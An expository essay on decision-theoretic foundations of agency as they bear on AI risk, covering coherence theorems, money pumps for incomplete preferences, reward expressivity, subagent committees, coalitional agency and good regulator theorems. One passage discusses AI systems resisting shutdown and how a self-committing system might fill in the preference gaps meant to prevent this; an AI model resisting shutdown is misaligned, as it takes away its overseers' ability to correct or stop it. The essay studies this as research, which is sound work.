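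Gustafsson addresses this by restricting how finely one may describe outcomes. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle unless "home" covers two different outcomes, as it might if staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Redescribing outcomes without limit could excuse any pattern of choices, so Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes differ only if it is rational to care about the difference. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory. It also requires a judgement about which goals are reasonable, the kind of premise Shah finds missing from the argument about AI.

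Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks Shah dismisses the argument too quickly. She argues that pressure towards coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, even if coherence doesn't guarantee it. This seems plausible for a system that already pursues recognisable ends inconsistently, since removing the inconsistency should make it better at reaching them, but it doesn't explain where those ends came from. In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, Shah writes that the case for danger from AI needs a separate argument that the AI will be goal-directed, and that plausible ones exist.

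### Whether any theorem makes the claim about losses

Shah was commenting on a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), who rejects the claim about losses. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examines the results that writers on AI cite as "coherence theorems" and finds that none of them shows that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

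| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage | Preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy the axioms | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can be led into a sure loss if their beliefs violate the rules of probability | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
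| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Omohundro's derivation has a similar gap, according to Thornley, because it treats an absence of cycles as if it produced a complete ranking.

Yudkowsky holds that many theorems with different starting points lead to expected utility, and that no rival theory has comparable support. Shah objected to Thornley's title and offered a small theorem. It assumes that an agent has a price for moving from any world to any other, with a negative price meaning that it demands payment, and that no round trip costs it money overall. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

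Thornley accepted this as a theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness by giving every pair of worlds a price, as Shah himself had pointed out. The two eventually agreed about the mathematics, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they put a theorem into plain English.

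### Incomplete preferences

An agent that has to choose between two options may still have incomplete preferences, because it can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer that pot. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Committees can have such gaps too, as the next section explains.

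The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a standard of rationality. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that the orthodox theory offers no advice to agents with incomplete preferences, although such preferences are common in everyday life, and argue for revising it to cover them. A gap in someone's preferences might also be *indeterminate*, meaning there is no fact about which option the person prefers. Gustafsson, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, considers the difference between determinate and indeterminate gaps crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

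In a simple money pump for preference gaps, the agent starts with the egg. It swaps the egg for the album, which it doesn't like any less, and then pays $1 to swap back, so it ends up with the egg and $1 poorer. Unlike the coffee drinker, the agent could have refused either trade without acting against a preference.

Thornley proposes a policy that blocks all pumps of this kind: the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent won't take it back at a cost of $1, so it keeps the album. The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance. Suppose the agent has given up the egg and must now choose between X and Y, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than the egg. The policy would conflict with a preference only if Y were worse than X.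 But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than the egg, and an agent that foresaw a choice between only X and Y would have kept the egg.

Gustafsson rejects policies that depend on past choices. He assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the free egg is gone, it is a sunk cost, so buying the egg back for $1 is permissible. In his view, the mistake is to give up the egg in the first place, since this might leave the agent worse off and can't lead to anything it prefers. An agent should therefore be cautious about such trades. But a seller can exploit a cautious agent with four offers, each made only if the agent has refused the ones before it:

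1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the offers.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and end the offers.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If the agent reached offer 4, it might accept and get the album for $1. To avoid that risk, it would take the free album at offer 3. So at offer 2 it would be choosing between the free album and the egg for $2, and might choose either. To avoid the risk of paying $2, it accepts offer 1 and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

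An agent that follows Thornley's policy also avoids this money pump. It won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1, and it won't pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free. It ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing. Gustafsson considers a similar rule, under which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He grants that the rule would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why it would be irrational to abandon a plan that one doesn't prefer to follow.

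Even if Gustafsson is right about that, Thornley's objection to the prediction about AI requires only that a capable agent could follow his policy, not that rationality requires it. Nothing in Gustafsson's argument rules out designing an agent that follows the policy. It remains uncertain whether training or competition would tend to produce such agents.

Another reply to Thornley is that the policy gradually completes the agent's preferences. An agent that trades the egg for the album and then refuses to buy the egg back behaves as if it had always preferred the album, so someone who saw only those choices could describe it with a utility function. But on another day the same agent might keep the egg, and a dollar more or less would not change its choice. A single complete ranking of eggs, albums and dollars would not predict that behavior.

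### Goals that a reward can express

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent can assign utility to whole histories, whereas in reinforcement learning the goal is usually defined by a reward at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

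One kind of inexpressible task is easy to work out. Suppose a mouse alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and we want it to use different levers in the two rooms. "Left then right" and "right then left" are equally acceptable. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the levers in each room. The acceptable policies must both earn the highest possible total, M, for one visit to each room:

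r₁(left) + r₂(right) = r₁(right) + r₂(left) = M

The totals for the two unacceptable policies, "always left" and "always right", contain the same four rewards in a different order, so together they also come to 2M. Neither policy can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Discounting later rewards doesn't change the result. If the mouse's state also recorded which lever it last used, we could reward it for changing levers.

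Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify what an agent's preferences must be like for reward to suffice. They apply the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to histories and add a fifth. Let t be one step, let A and B be possible continuations, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. The agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

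- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B alone
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A alone

With γ = 1, this means that putting t in front of a continuation changes its value by the same amount whatever the continuation is. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

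for every history h.

A mouse that likes variety satisfies the first four axioms and violates the fifth. Suppose that an apple alone or a pear alone is worth 1, an apple followed by a pear is worth 2, and an apple followed by another apple is worth only 1. Let t and A each stand for eating an apple, and B for eating a pear. With γ = 1, the first lottery is worth 1 on average and the second 1.5, and no other value of γ makes them equal. The mouse can still maximise expected utility, but no assignment of rewards to individual meals represents its preferences.

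Markov rewards can't express every goal that a utility function can, but restricting goals to them doesn't solve the triviality problem. The construction from the first section still works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, if it assigns the 1s and 0s to single actions instead of whole histories.

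## Outcome-influencing systems and groups of agents

The axioms of expected utility apply to one agent's preferences, but firms, committees and markets consist of many agents who want different things. Tristan Trim, who works on AI alignment, has proposed the term *outcome-influencing system* to cover both groups and individuals. It means any system that has preferences and uses its capabilities to make the outcomes it prefers more likely. On his projects page, *Tristan's projects*, Trim writes that he is the idea's only contributor and wants either collaborators or people who can show him that he should abandon it. The proposal is at an early stage and has no theorems, and Trim doesn't think he has made much progress on classifying the systems it covers.

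### A deliberately broad category

Trim chose "influencing" over "steering" because steering suggests competence. If two equally capable agents pull the same environment in opposite directions, neither steers it, but both influence it. He chose "system" over "process" because he wanted a word for physical objects as well as for what they do. He avoided the word "intelligence" because people disagree about what it means. He divides capability into skill, access to resources, and versatility. Two systems may not be comparable in capability. If one can do A and B and the other can do A and C, neither is more capable until someone decides how much B and C matter.

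Trim hopes to classify these systems by properties such as their *substrate* (what they are made of) and how they connect to one another. A thermostat's substrate is electromechanical, an animal's is biochemical, and a company's consists of people and their technology. He even counts ideas that spread between people's minds as outcome-influencing systems.

One of his two main claims is that such systems overlap and contain one another. Two carpenters who share a saw are separate systems, but the saw is part of both, because neither could cut wood without it. If they are brothers who run a family business, the business is a third system that contains them both.

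The other claim is that members of a system need not share its preferences. An employee may work for a company that is trying to eliminate the employee's job. Trim also describes a "dysfunctional romance" that continues as if it preferred both lovers to suffer, although they would be better off apart. He concludes that people who build or join a system can't assume its preferences match their own, and need to find out how it represents its preferences or infer them from its behaviour.

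### Separating preferences from capabilities

Flint counted the ball in the valley as an optimizing system, and Trim divides a similar example into parts. In Trim's account, a ball alone prefers to roll, which its roundness expresses. The ball and gravity together prefer rolling downhill. Only the ball, gravity and the hill together prefer the ball to be at one particular place, the bottom. Trim means "preference" literally, as the same kind of thing people have.

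He then suspects that the ball's preference for rolling downhill and its capability to do so are almost the same thing. In a thermostat they are separate, because the knob encodes the preferred temperature and the heater provides the capability. Trim suggests that the two separate when a small symbolic part can change what the whole system does without changing the rest of the system, which is close to Flint's retargetability.

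Even with a thermostat, an observer may not be able to tell preference from capability by behaviour alone. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and its heater can supply at most 2,000 watts. When it is 0°C outside, the room reaches 20°C whether the knob is set to 20°C or 25°C, because the heater can do no more. When it is 10°C outside, the two settings give 20°C and 25°C. The observer can therefore separate preference from capability by changing the conditions or looking at the knob. A ball rolling down a hill has no knob, and reshaping the hill changes both where the ball ends up and where it can reach.

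Trim hopes that researchers studying the internal workings of neural networks will find something like the knob in systems that nobody designed with one. This assumes that such systems have separable preferences.

### Objections to the category

One reader worried that a definition covering so much would lose its meaning. Trim shares the worry, but would rather start with a definition that is too broad and then describe the differences between the things it covers. It covers even the bottle cap, whose capabilities are extremely narrow, and it may cover far too much. Trim notes that he could draw a boundary around any piece of the world and give it a preference for doing whatever it does. He calls this nonsense and would like to be able to say exactly why. This is the triviality problem, and his definition doesn't yet include a solution to it, such as a limit on which preferences count.

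The same reader doubted that it is worth treating a person and the same person with a notebook as two systems. Trim replied that fuzzy boundaries can still be useful, and that he would normally count people's notebooks as part of them because what they write down affects what they do later. But he also imagined that his ADHD was somewhat worse and that gremlins swapped two notebooks while he slept, so that each day he took on the personality and tasks described in whichever one he found. In that case, the notebooks almost seem to be the systems, and Trim seems to be a resource they share.

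A reader of *Tristan's projects* objected that thermostats and most software are safe, so the danger comes from powerful machine-learning models rather than from outcome-influencing systems in general. Trim compared such models to the explosive C-4, which becomes dangerous when part of something else. He also cited markets, cults and diseases as systems that are possibly or actually unsafe, and hopes that studying well-understood systems will help with the others. Someone else advised him to treat the concept as a hypothesis and promote it only after it had produced results. He agreed that this was good advice, though he thinks much of the concept's benefit is in making explanations easier. So far the proposal provides a vocabulary, and the provable results about groups come from other work.

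### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that maximise expected utility. It has three conditions:

1. Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so member i has a utility function uᵢ.
2. The group's preferences among the same lotteries also satisfy the axioms, so the group has a utility function U.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

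Then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

By the third condition, two lotteries are equally good for the group if each member has the same expected utility under both, so the members' expected utilities determine the group's. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and the group's, in the proportions of the mixture. The function from the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

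The third condition alone allows negative weights. The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers X to Y whenever at least one member does and none prefers Y. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. Because each member's utility has an arbitrary unit, a weight of 2 doesn't by itself mean that a member counts double.

The theorem limits how far a group's preferences can depart from its members'. Trim's example of a company that eliminates an employee's job is compatible with it, since gains to the other members may outweigh that employee's loss. In his example of the unhappy couple, both lovers would prefer to separate, so no positive weighting of their preferences would favour staying together. Either their relationship isn't an expected utility maximiser, or it disregards preferences that both of them share.

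Harsanyi's members also agree on the probabilities, because these are part of the description of each lottery. Suppose instead that Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain and Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They consider a bet in which Ann gains 1 unit of utility and Ben loses 1 if it rains, and the reverse happens if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 0.8, so both want the bet. But a group that adds their utilities with equal weights gets a total of 0 whether or not it rains, so it has no reason to want the bet, whatever probability it assigns to rain.

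### A committee that moves only by unanimity

A group can also respect its members' shared preferences without being an expected utility maximiser. Consider a committee of two that changes its current option only if neither member objects. Their utilities for three options are:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 3 |
| r | 2 | 0.5 |

Both members prefer p to r, so the committee ranks p above r. It doesn't rank q against either of them, because Member 1 likes q least and Member 2 likes it most. Its preferences are therefore incomplete. It also isn't indifferent between q and the other two, because then p, q and r would all have the same utility, which contradicts the ranking of p above r.

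Nobody can lead this committee from p to r. Member 1 vetoes a move from p to either r or q, and Member 2 would veto a move from q to r. The agent with the egg and the album lost a dollar because it was willing to trade in both directions between options it didn't rank. The committee stays where it is, so it avoids that loss without remembering what it has turned down.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that such committees can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for p, q and r.

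Wentworth's main application is to preferences that depend on history. For example, a person might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can model this by splitting "New York" into two internal states that look the same from outside. The person can't move directly between these states, so there is a gap between them. In a market, the hidden state is how wealth is divided among the traders. Two markets with the same prices may hold different assets because their traders became rich in different ways, and the traders won't agree to redistribute their wealth. Wentworth therefore thought a market could be efficient without a utility function, and he guessed that human minds also resemble committees.

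The representation does not show that a system really contains such members. One commenter noted that a single agent may fail to rank two options because it lacks information or time to compute. Others thought that the result depended entirely on the unanimity rule, or that a mind would more plausibly decide by majority. A defender replied that only the parts strong enough to block a decision need to agree. This makes the model more plausible but less definite, since the members may change from one decision to the next. *Why Subagents?* also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth called the extension to members that assign probabilities a wide-open problem.

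### Contracts between members

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that a committee with incomplete preferences can often do better by its own standards if its members agree in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth had overlooked this possibility until Nate Soares persuaded him of it.

Suppose the committee starts at r with probability 1/4 and at q otherwise. It then gets one offer, to move to q if it is at r or to p if it is at q. One member vetoes each move, so the committee stays where it is. On average, Member 1 gets 1.25 and Member 2 gets 2.375.

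If both gave up their vetoes completely, Member 2's average would fall to 1.5, because the committee would move from q to p so often. So Member 1 always allows the move from r to q, but Member 2 allows the move from q to p only with probability 1/3. The committee now ends at q three times in four, as before, and at p instead of r the rest of the time. Member 1's average rises to 1.5 and Member 2's to 2.5.

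Wentworth calls preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either. The committee's preferences were strongly incomplete, and he argues that such preferences always allow such a contract. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them, provided we treat the remaining gaps as indifferences. So if members keep making contracts until no improvement is left, the committee becomes a utility maximiser.

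This shows only that the original committee was missing a possible gain, which is a weaker criticism than showing that it could be led into a loss. The argument also needs a way to hold members to the contract, since Member 1 would like to restore the veto whenever the committee is at r. *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as an intuitive sketch and lists several gaps. Members with different beliefs about future offers may not find a contract that suits them all, although they could also bet with each other. And the model's members look ahead when they sign, yet judge each later trade only by its immediate result. That would make sense if a designer or evolution had set their preferences beforehand.

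The argument affects Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If such a system can commit itself, it may have a reason to fill in the gaps in its preferences that keep it safe. Most economists deny that a real market behaves like a single agent. Wentworth concludes that if they are right, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

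### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a theory of agency that applies at every scale, from parts of a mind to people, companies and countries. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), he argues that expected utility maximisation is not that theory because it treats beliefs and goals as separate, although agents express both in the same concepts. For example, someone who wants to save a species may learn that biologists now divide it into two, which changes both the goals and the beliefs they can have. Active inference represents goals and beliefs alike as predictions, but this doesn't explain how parts with conflicting goals reach a decision.

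Ngo's alternative, *coalitional agency*, treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. By Harsanyi's theorem, a coalition that maximises expected utility and respects its members' shared preferences must maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Members then have a reason to lie about their utilities. In the example above, p and q both score 4 with equal weights, but if Member 1 claims that p is worth 5 instead of 3, the coalition chooses p. A coalition therefore needs an *incentive compatible* procedure, in which members do not gain by misreporting what they want.

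Fairness causes a different problem. Suppose two members want a prize that only one can have, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. If the group adds their expected utilities with equal weights, giving the prize to either member scores 1, and so does tossing a coin. Many people would prefer the coin, but that violates independence, which requires a mix of two equally good options to be just as good as either. A group could instead multiply the members' expected utilities. Giving the prize to one member then scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin scores ½ × ½ = ¼. Ngo has said that he is trying to extend ideas related to *geometric rationality*, which uses products or geometric averages where expected utility theory uses sums.

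The product rule has a drawback too, because a group that follows it would never award the prize unless something bound the group to the result of the toss. After the coin lands, giving the prize to the winner still scores 0 and another toss scores ¼, so the group would want to toss again. Like Wentworth's contracts, this kind of coalition depends on its members' ability to keep agreements.

Ngo proposes coalitional agency as a research direction and has not yet fully defined it. He hopes it could also describe how parts of one mind should reason about each other. In one version of a puzzle about choosing between $5 and $10, one part of an agent works out the value of taking the $5 and another works out the value of taking the $10. The agent chooses well only if the two parts reason about each other correctly, and it isn't yet clear how they should do this.

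One commenter expects any theory that ignores scale to miss much of what people want to predict. In the commenter's view, how far ahead an agent plans depends on how quickly competition could remove it, so a company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it within that time. Agents also cooperate in groups about as large as those that selection acts on as a unit, such as ant colonies. The commenter adds that even these two rules wouldn't explain how millions of people build a country with a space programme.

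## Whether a good regulator must model what it regulates

The last two sections were about what agents and groups prefer. This one is about what a system must contain to bring about the outcome it prefers. Cyberneticists studied this question for *regulators*, systems that respond to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made the best-known claim, that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Their theorem proves much less, and later researchers have tried to repair or replace it.

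### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby had already found that the capacity of an information channel limits the amount of regulation. The simplest version of this limit only requires counting possibilities.

Suppose the weather cools a room by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, and a heater can add 1 degree or nothing. The table gives the room's final temperature relative to its setting.

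| | Cools by 0 | Cools by 1 | Cools by 2 | Cools by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Heater on | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

No temperature appears twice in the same row. Each final temperature can therefore result from at most two kinds of weather, one with the heater off and one with it on, so four kinds of weather must produce at least two final temperatures. The regulator achieves this minimum if it turns the heater on only when the weather cools the room by 1 or 3 degrees, so that the room ends up at 0 or −2. In bits, the variety of the disturbances is log₂ 4 = 2 and that of the responses is log₂ 2 = 1, so the variety of the outcomes is at least 2 − 1 = 1.

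Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. The Principia Cybernetica page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and K is the variety that passive buffering removes. If thick walls reduced the four kinds of weather to two effects, cooling the room by 0 or 1 degree, K would be 1 bit and the heater could always keep the room at its setting. A lack of information can also limit regulation. A heater with four settings could cancel all four kinds of weather, but if its sensor reports only "mild" or "cold", it can use just two of those settings, and at least two final temperatures remain.

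The law follows from counting alone, provided that no response has the same result for two different disturbances. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may cause controller designers to miss options. For example, someone might be able to seal the room so well that the weather has no effect, and that single response would deal with all four disturbances. The formula still holds if we count the seal as buffering, but a designer who counted only the heater's settings would not have thought of sealing the room.

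### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The law limits how well a regulator can do but doesn't specify how it should respond. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, examined the responses of the best possible regulator. Their setup is as follows:

- The system is in a state S, and each state has a fixed probability.
- The regulator makes a response R, with a probability p(R | S) that can depend on the state.
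- The response and the state together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S).
- A regulator is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always makes the same response when the system is in the same state, so its response is a function of that state, R = h(S).

To see why, suppose the four kinds of weather are equally likely, and the regulator takes the best action except when the weather cools the room by 3 degrees, when it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on the heater. The room then ends up at 0 with probability 1/2, at −2 with probability 3/8 and at −3 with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.41 bits. Always turning on the heater in that weather moves the probability at −3 to −2, which is already more likely. This makes the distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy to 1 bit.

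By the same argument, an optimal regulator never randomises between responses that lead to different outcomes. It may still randomise between responses that lead to the same outcome. If the room had two identical heaters, the regulator could toss a coin to choose between them without affecting the temperature. Conant and Ashby regard such randomising as unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves exactly one response for each state.

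They concluded from this that the designer of a regulator, such as a system for controlling the traffic around an airport, could no longer treat making a model as optional. They also concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment, and they thought this could be the basis of a "theoretical neurology".

### Why critics think the theorem is weaker than its title

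Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an optimal regulator may not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. Critics mostly object to their use of the word "model". The theorem shows only that the system's state determines the regulator's response, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that the response may be the same in every state. If sealing a room works in all weather, a regulator that always seals it is optimal and counts as a model of the weather, even though its response carries no information about the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

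The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state of the system. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) notes that a regulator could then count as a model of a very complicated system just by copying its input, without having to infer anything from incomplete evidence.

Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that meets it by reliably heating a room to 350°F. In the room with four kinds of weather, the optimal regulator leaves the temperature 2 degrees too low half the time. If the heater also came on when the weather cooled the room by 2 degrees, the four outcomes would be 0, 0, −1 and −2. These are closer to the setting on average, but their entropy is 1.5 bits instead of 1, so this regulator is worse by Conant and Ashby's criterion.

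A reader of the follow-up post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that the theorem doesn't even cover a room thermostat, which responds to the outcome over time and, in the reader's view, regulates the temperature without modelling anything. The author replied that the theorem describes a toy model and is probably of little use in practical control engineering.

Conant and Ashby discussed regulators that respond to errors, but thought them inferior because they can correct an error only after it occurs. They preferred regulators that respond to the cause of the disturbance. A cow in a stream of icy air, for example, senses the cold at its skin and produces more heat before its blood has cooled.

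### Limited memory and many tasks

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first lets the regulator see only some evidence X about the state S, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior probabilities for S, the regulator faces the same decision in both cases. A regulator that does not vary its response needlessly will respond to both in the same way, so its response is a function of the posterior.

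*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the same result for entropy. The entropy case is less straightforward because the best response to one piece of evidence can depend on the responses to the others. The post stresses that all these results are about behaviour, not internal structure. A regulator could satisfy them with a lookup table that pairs each piece of evidence with a response, without calculating a posterior.

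Wentworth adds a memory to the regulator in order to reach a conclusion about what is inside it. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M, and later receives a second signal Y that determines which task it faces. It must then act using only M and Y.

Suppose a mouse notices one of four smells, a, b, c or d, which fades before the mouse can act. Cheese is worth 1, and in the second task the mouse can take a guaranteed crumb worth 0.75 instead of looking for the cheese.

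| Smell | Probability that the cheese is on the left | Best action, no crumb | Best action, crumb available |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | Left | Left |
| b | 0.9 | Left | Left |
| c | 0.6 | Left | Take the crumb |
| d | 0.2 | Right | Right |

If there were never a crumb, the mouse would only need to remember "left" or "right". Because it might face either task, it has to remember whether the probability was 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2, but it has no reason to distinguish smell a from smell b. The smallest memory that allows it to act optimally therefore has three states, one for each posterior.

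In general, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* shows that M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior under four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep the earlier information until it acts.
3. The regulator stores as little information as it can while still acting optimally.
4. For any two different posteriors, there is some possible task for which the best response differs.

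The fourth condition ensures that an optimal regulator's memory contains at least the posterior, and the third ensures that it contains nothing else. An animal that remembered more than it needed would still have the information in the model.

This result comes much closer than the original theorem to what people usually mean by a model. But its conditions are hard to meet, since real animals don't decide optimally and may never face tasks varied enough to separate every pair of posteriors. The result also doesn't determine how the memory encodes the posterior. The mouse could use any three distinguishable marks, so its memory need not store the probabilities as numbers. The next section covers theorems that recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices.

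### The internal model principle

Engineers have a different result for controllers that respond to errors. Suppose the weather cools the room by a constant d = 3 degrees and the heater adds u degrees, so the room is e = d − u degrees below its setting. A controller that sets u = 2e settles at e = 1 and u = 2. It can't eliminate the error, because with no error it would turn the heater off.

An *integral controller* instead adds a fraction of each new error to its previous output:

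uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + 0.5 eₙ

If the heater's output u starts at 0, the error is 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, and keeps halving as u approaches 3. Once the error is gone, u stays at 3, so the heater keeps cancelling the effect of the weather.

The constant disturbance follows the rule dₙ₊₁ = dₙ. When there is no error, the controller follows the same rule, uₙ₊₁ = uₙ. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976 that this match is necessary for linear systems, a result called the *internal model principle*. A feedback controller that removes the error completely, and still does so after small changes to the system, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

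The requirement about small changes matters because a controller with no feedback and a fixed output of 3 would leave the room 0.3 degrees too cold if the heater lost a tenth of its power. The integral controller would raise u to about 3.33 and still remove the whole error. The copy also has to match the kind of disturbance. If the weather's cooling effect grew by 0.1 degrees at every step, the integral controller would end up leaving the room permanently 0.2 degrees too cold, because one integrator can reproduce a constant but not a steady trend. A second integrator could remove that error.

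The "model" here is only a number that stays the same unless an error changes it. It includes nothing about the walls, the heater or why the weather is cold. Thobani thinks this principle also defines "model" far too permissively, so that the term applies even to systems that don't use an internal model. A defender could reply that the stored number tracks the weather, since it always settles in proportion to d. But the principle requires that the controller and the disturbance follow the same rule, and that alone doesn't show that the controller predicts anything.

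### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a regulator as having a model if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that change sensibly as new information arrives. Under this definition, a model need not resemble the thing it models.

They consider a regulator and an environment that interact in discrete steps without any randomness. The regulator's state x determines its action. The environment, in state y, reacts by moving to a new state and sending back a sensor signal, and the regulator then updates its own state. An observer chooses a *good set* G of combined states (x, y), which expresses the goal. The regulator is *good* if there is a *regulating set* R such that

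- R contains at least one combined state,
- every combined state in R is also in G, and
- if the combined system starts in R, it stays in R.

This definition covers the thermostat that, according to the critic above, regulates without a model. Suppose the thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by 1 degree per step while the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree while it is off. The thermostat switches on when the new temperature is 19°C or lower, switches off at 21°C or higher, and otherwise stays as it is. The good set contains all combined states in which the room is between 19°C and 21°C. If the thermostat starts on, with the room at 19°C, the system goes through a cycle:

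(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

These four combined states form a regulating set R. The belief that goes with each thermostat state is the set of temperatures that accompany it in R. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" the room is at 19 or 20. When it is off, it "believes" the room is at 20 or 21.

Now imagine a person who knows that the thermostat is on and that the room is at 19 or 20. One step later, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor shows that it is at least 21, the person can conclude that it is exactly 21. The thermostat has meanwhile switched off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the right answer. If the sensor reads 20, the person knows the exact temperature, but the thermostat stays on and its belief is still "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose precision in this way, as long as they never exclude a state that is still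 possible. If ψ(x) is the belief for state x, and x′ is the regulator's next state, the rule is

update(ψ(x), action, signal) ⊆ ψ(x′)

where the left-hand side is the set of environment states that remain possible after the action and the signal.

The theorem is that a regulator is good, with regulating set R, if and only if the beliefs derived from R follow this rule, at least one of them is non-empty, and each belief implies that the goal is currently satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs and the regulating set contain the same information. The system never leaves R if and only if whatever is possible under the present belief leads to something the next belief allows.

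The good set can also be about the regulator itself, as when an animal keeps its body temperature within limits. The beliefs are still about the environment, so Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that anything that regulates itself well must have a model of its surroundings. This resembles the free energy principle, and their work grew partly out of an effort to remove some of that principle's approximations and technical assumptions. They don't know whether the two are precisely connected.

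The theorem applies so widely partly because its definition of regulation requires little. The regulating set R may contain a single combined state, so a heater that is stuck off is a good regulator of a room that happens to stay at 20°C. The beliefs attributed to a regulator also depend on the observer's choices. If temperatures from 18°C to 22°C are acceptable, an observer can use a larger regulating set, in which "on" means "18 to 21" and "off" means "19 to 22". The narrower beliefs are still consistent. A later section discusses whether any such attribution is objective.

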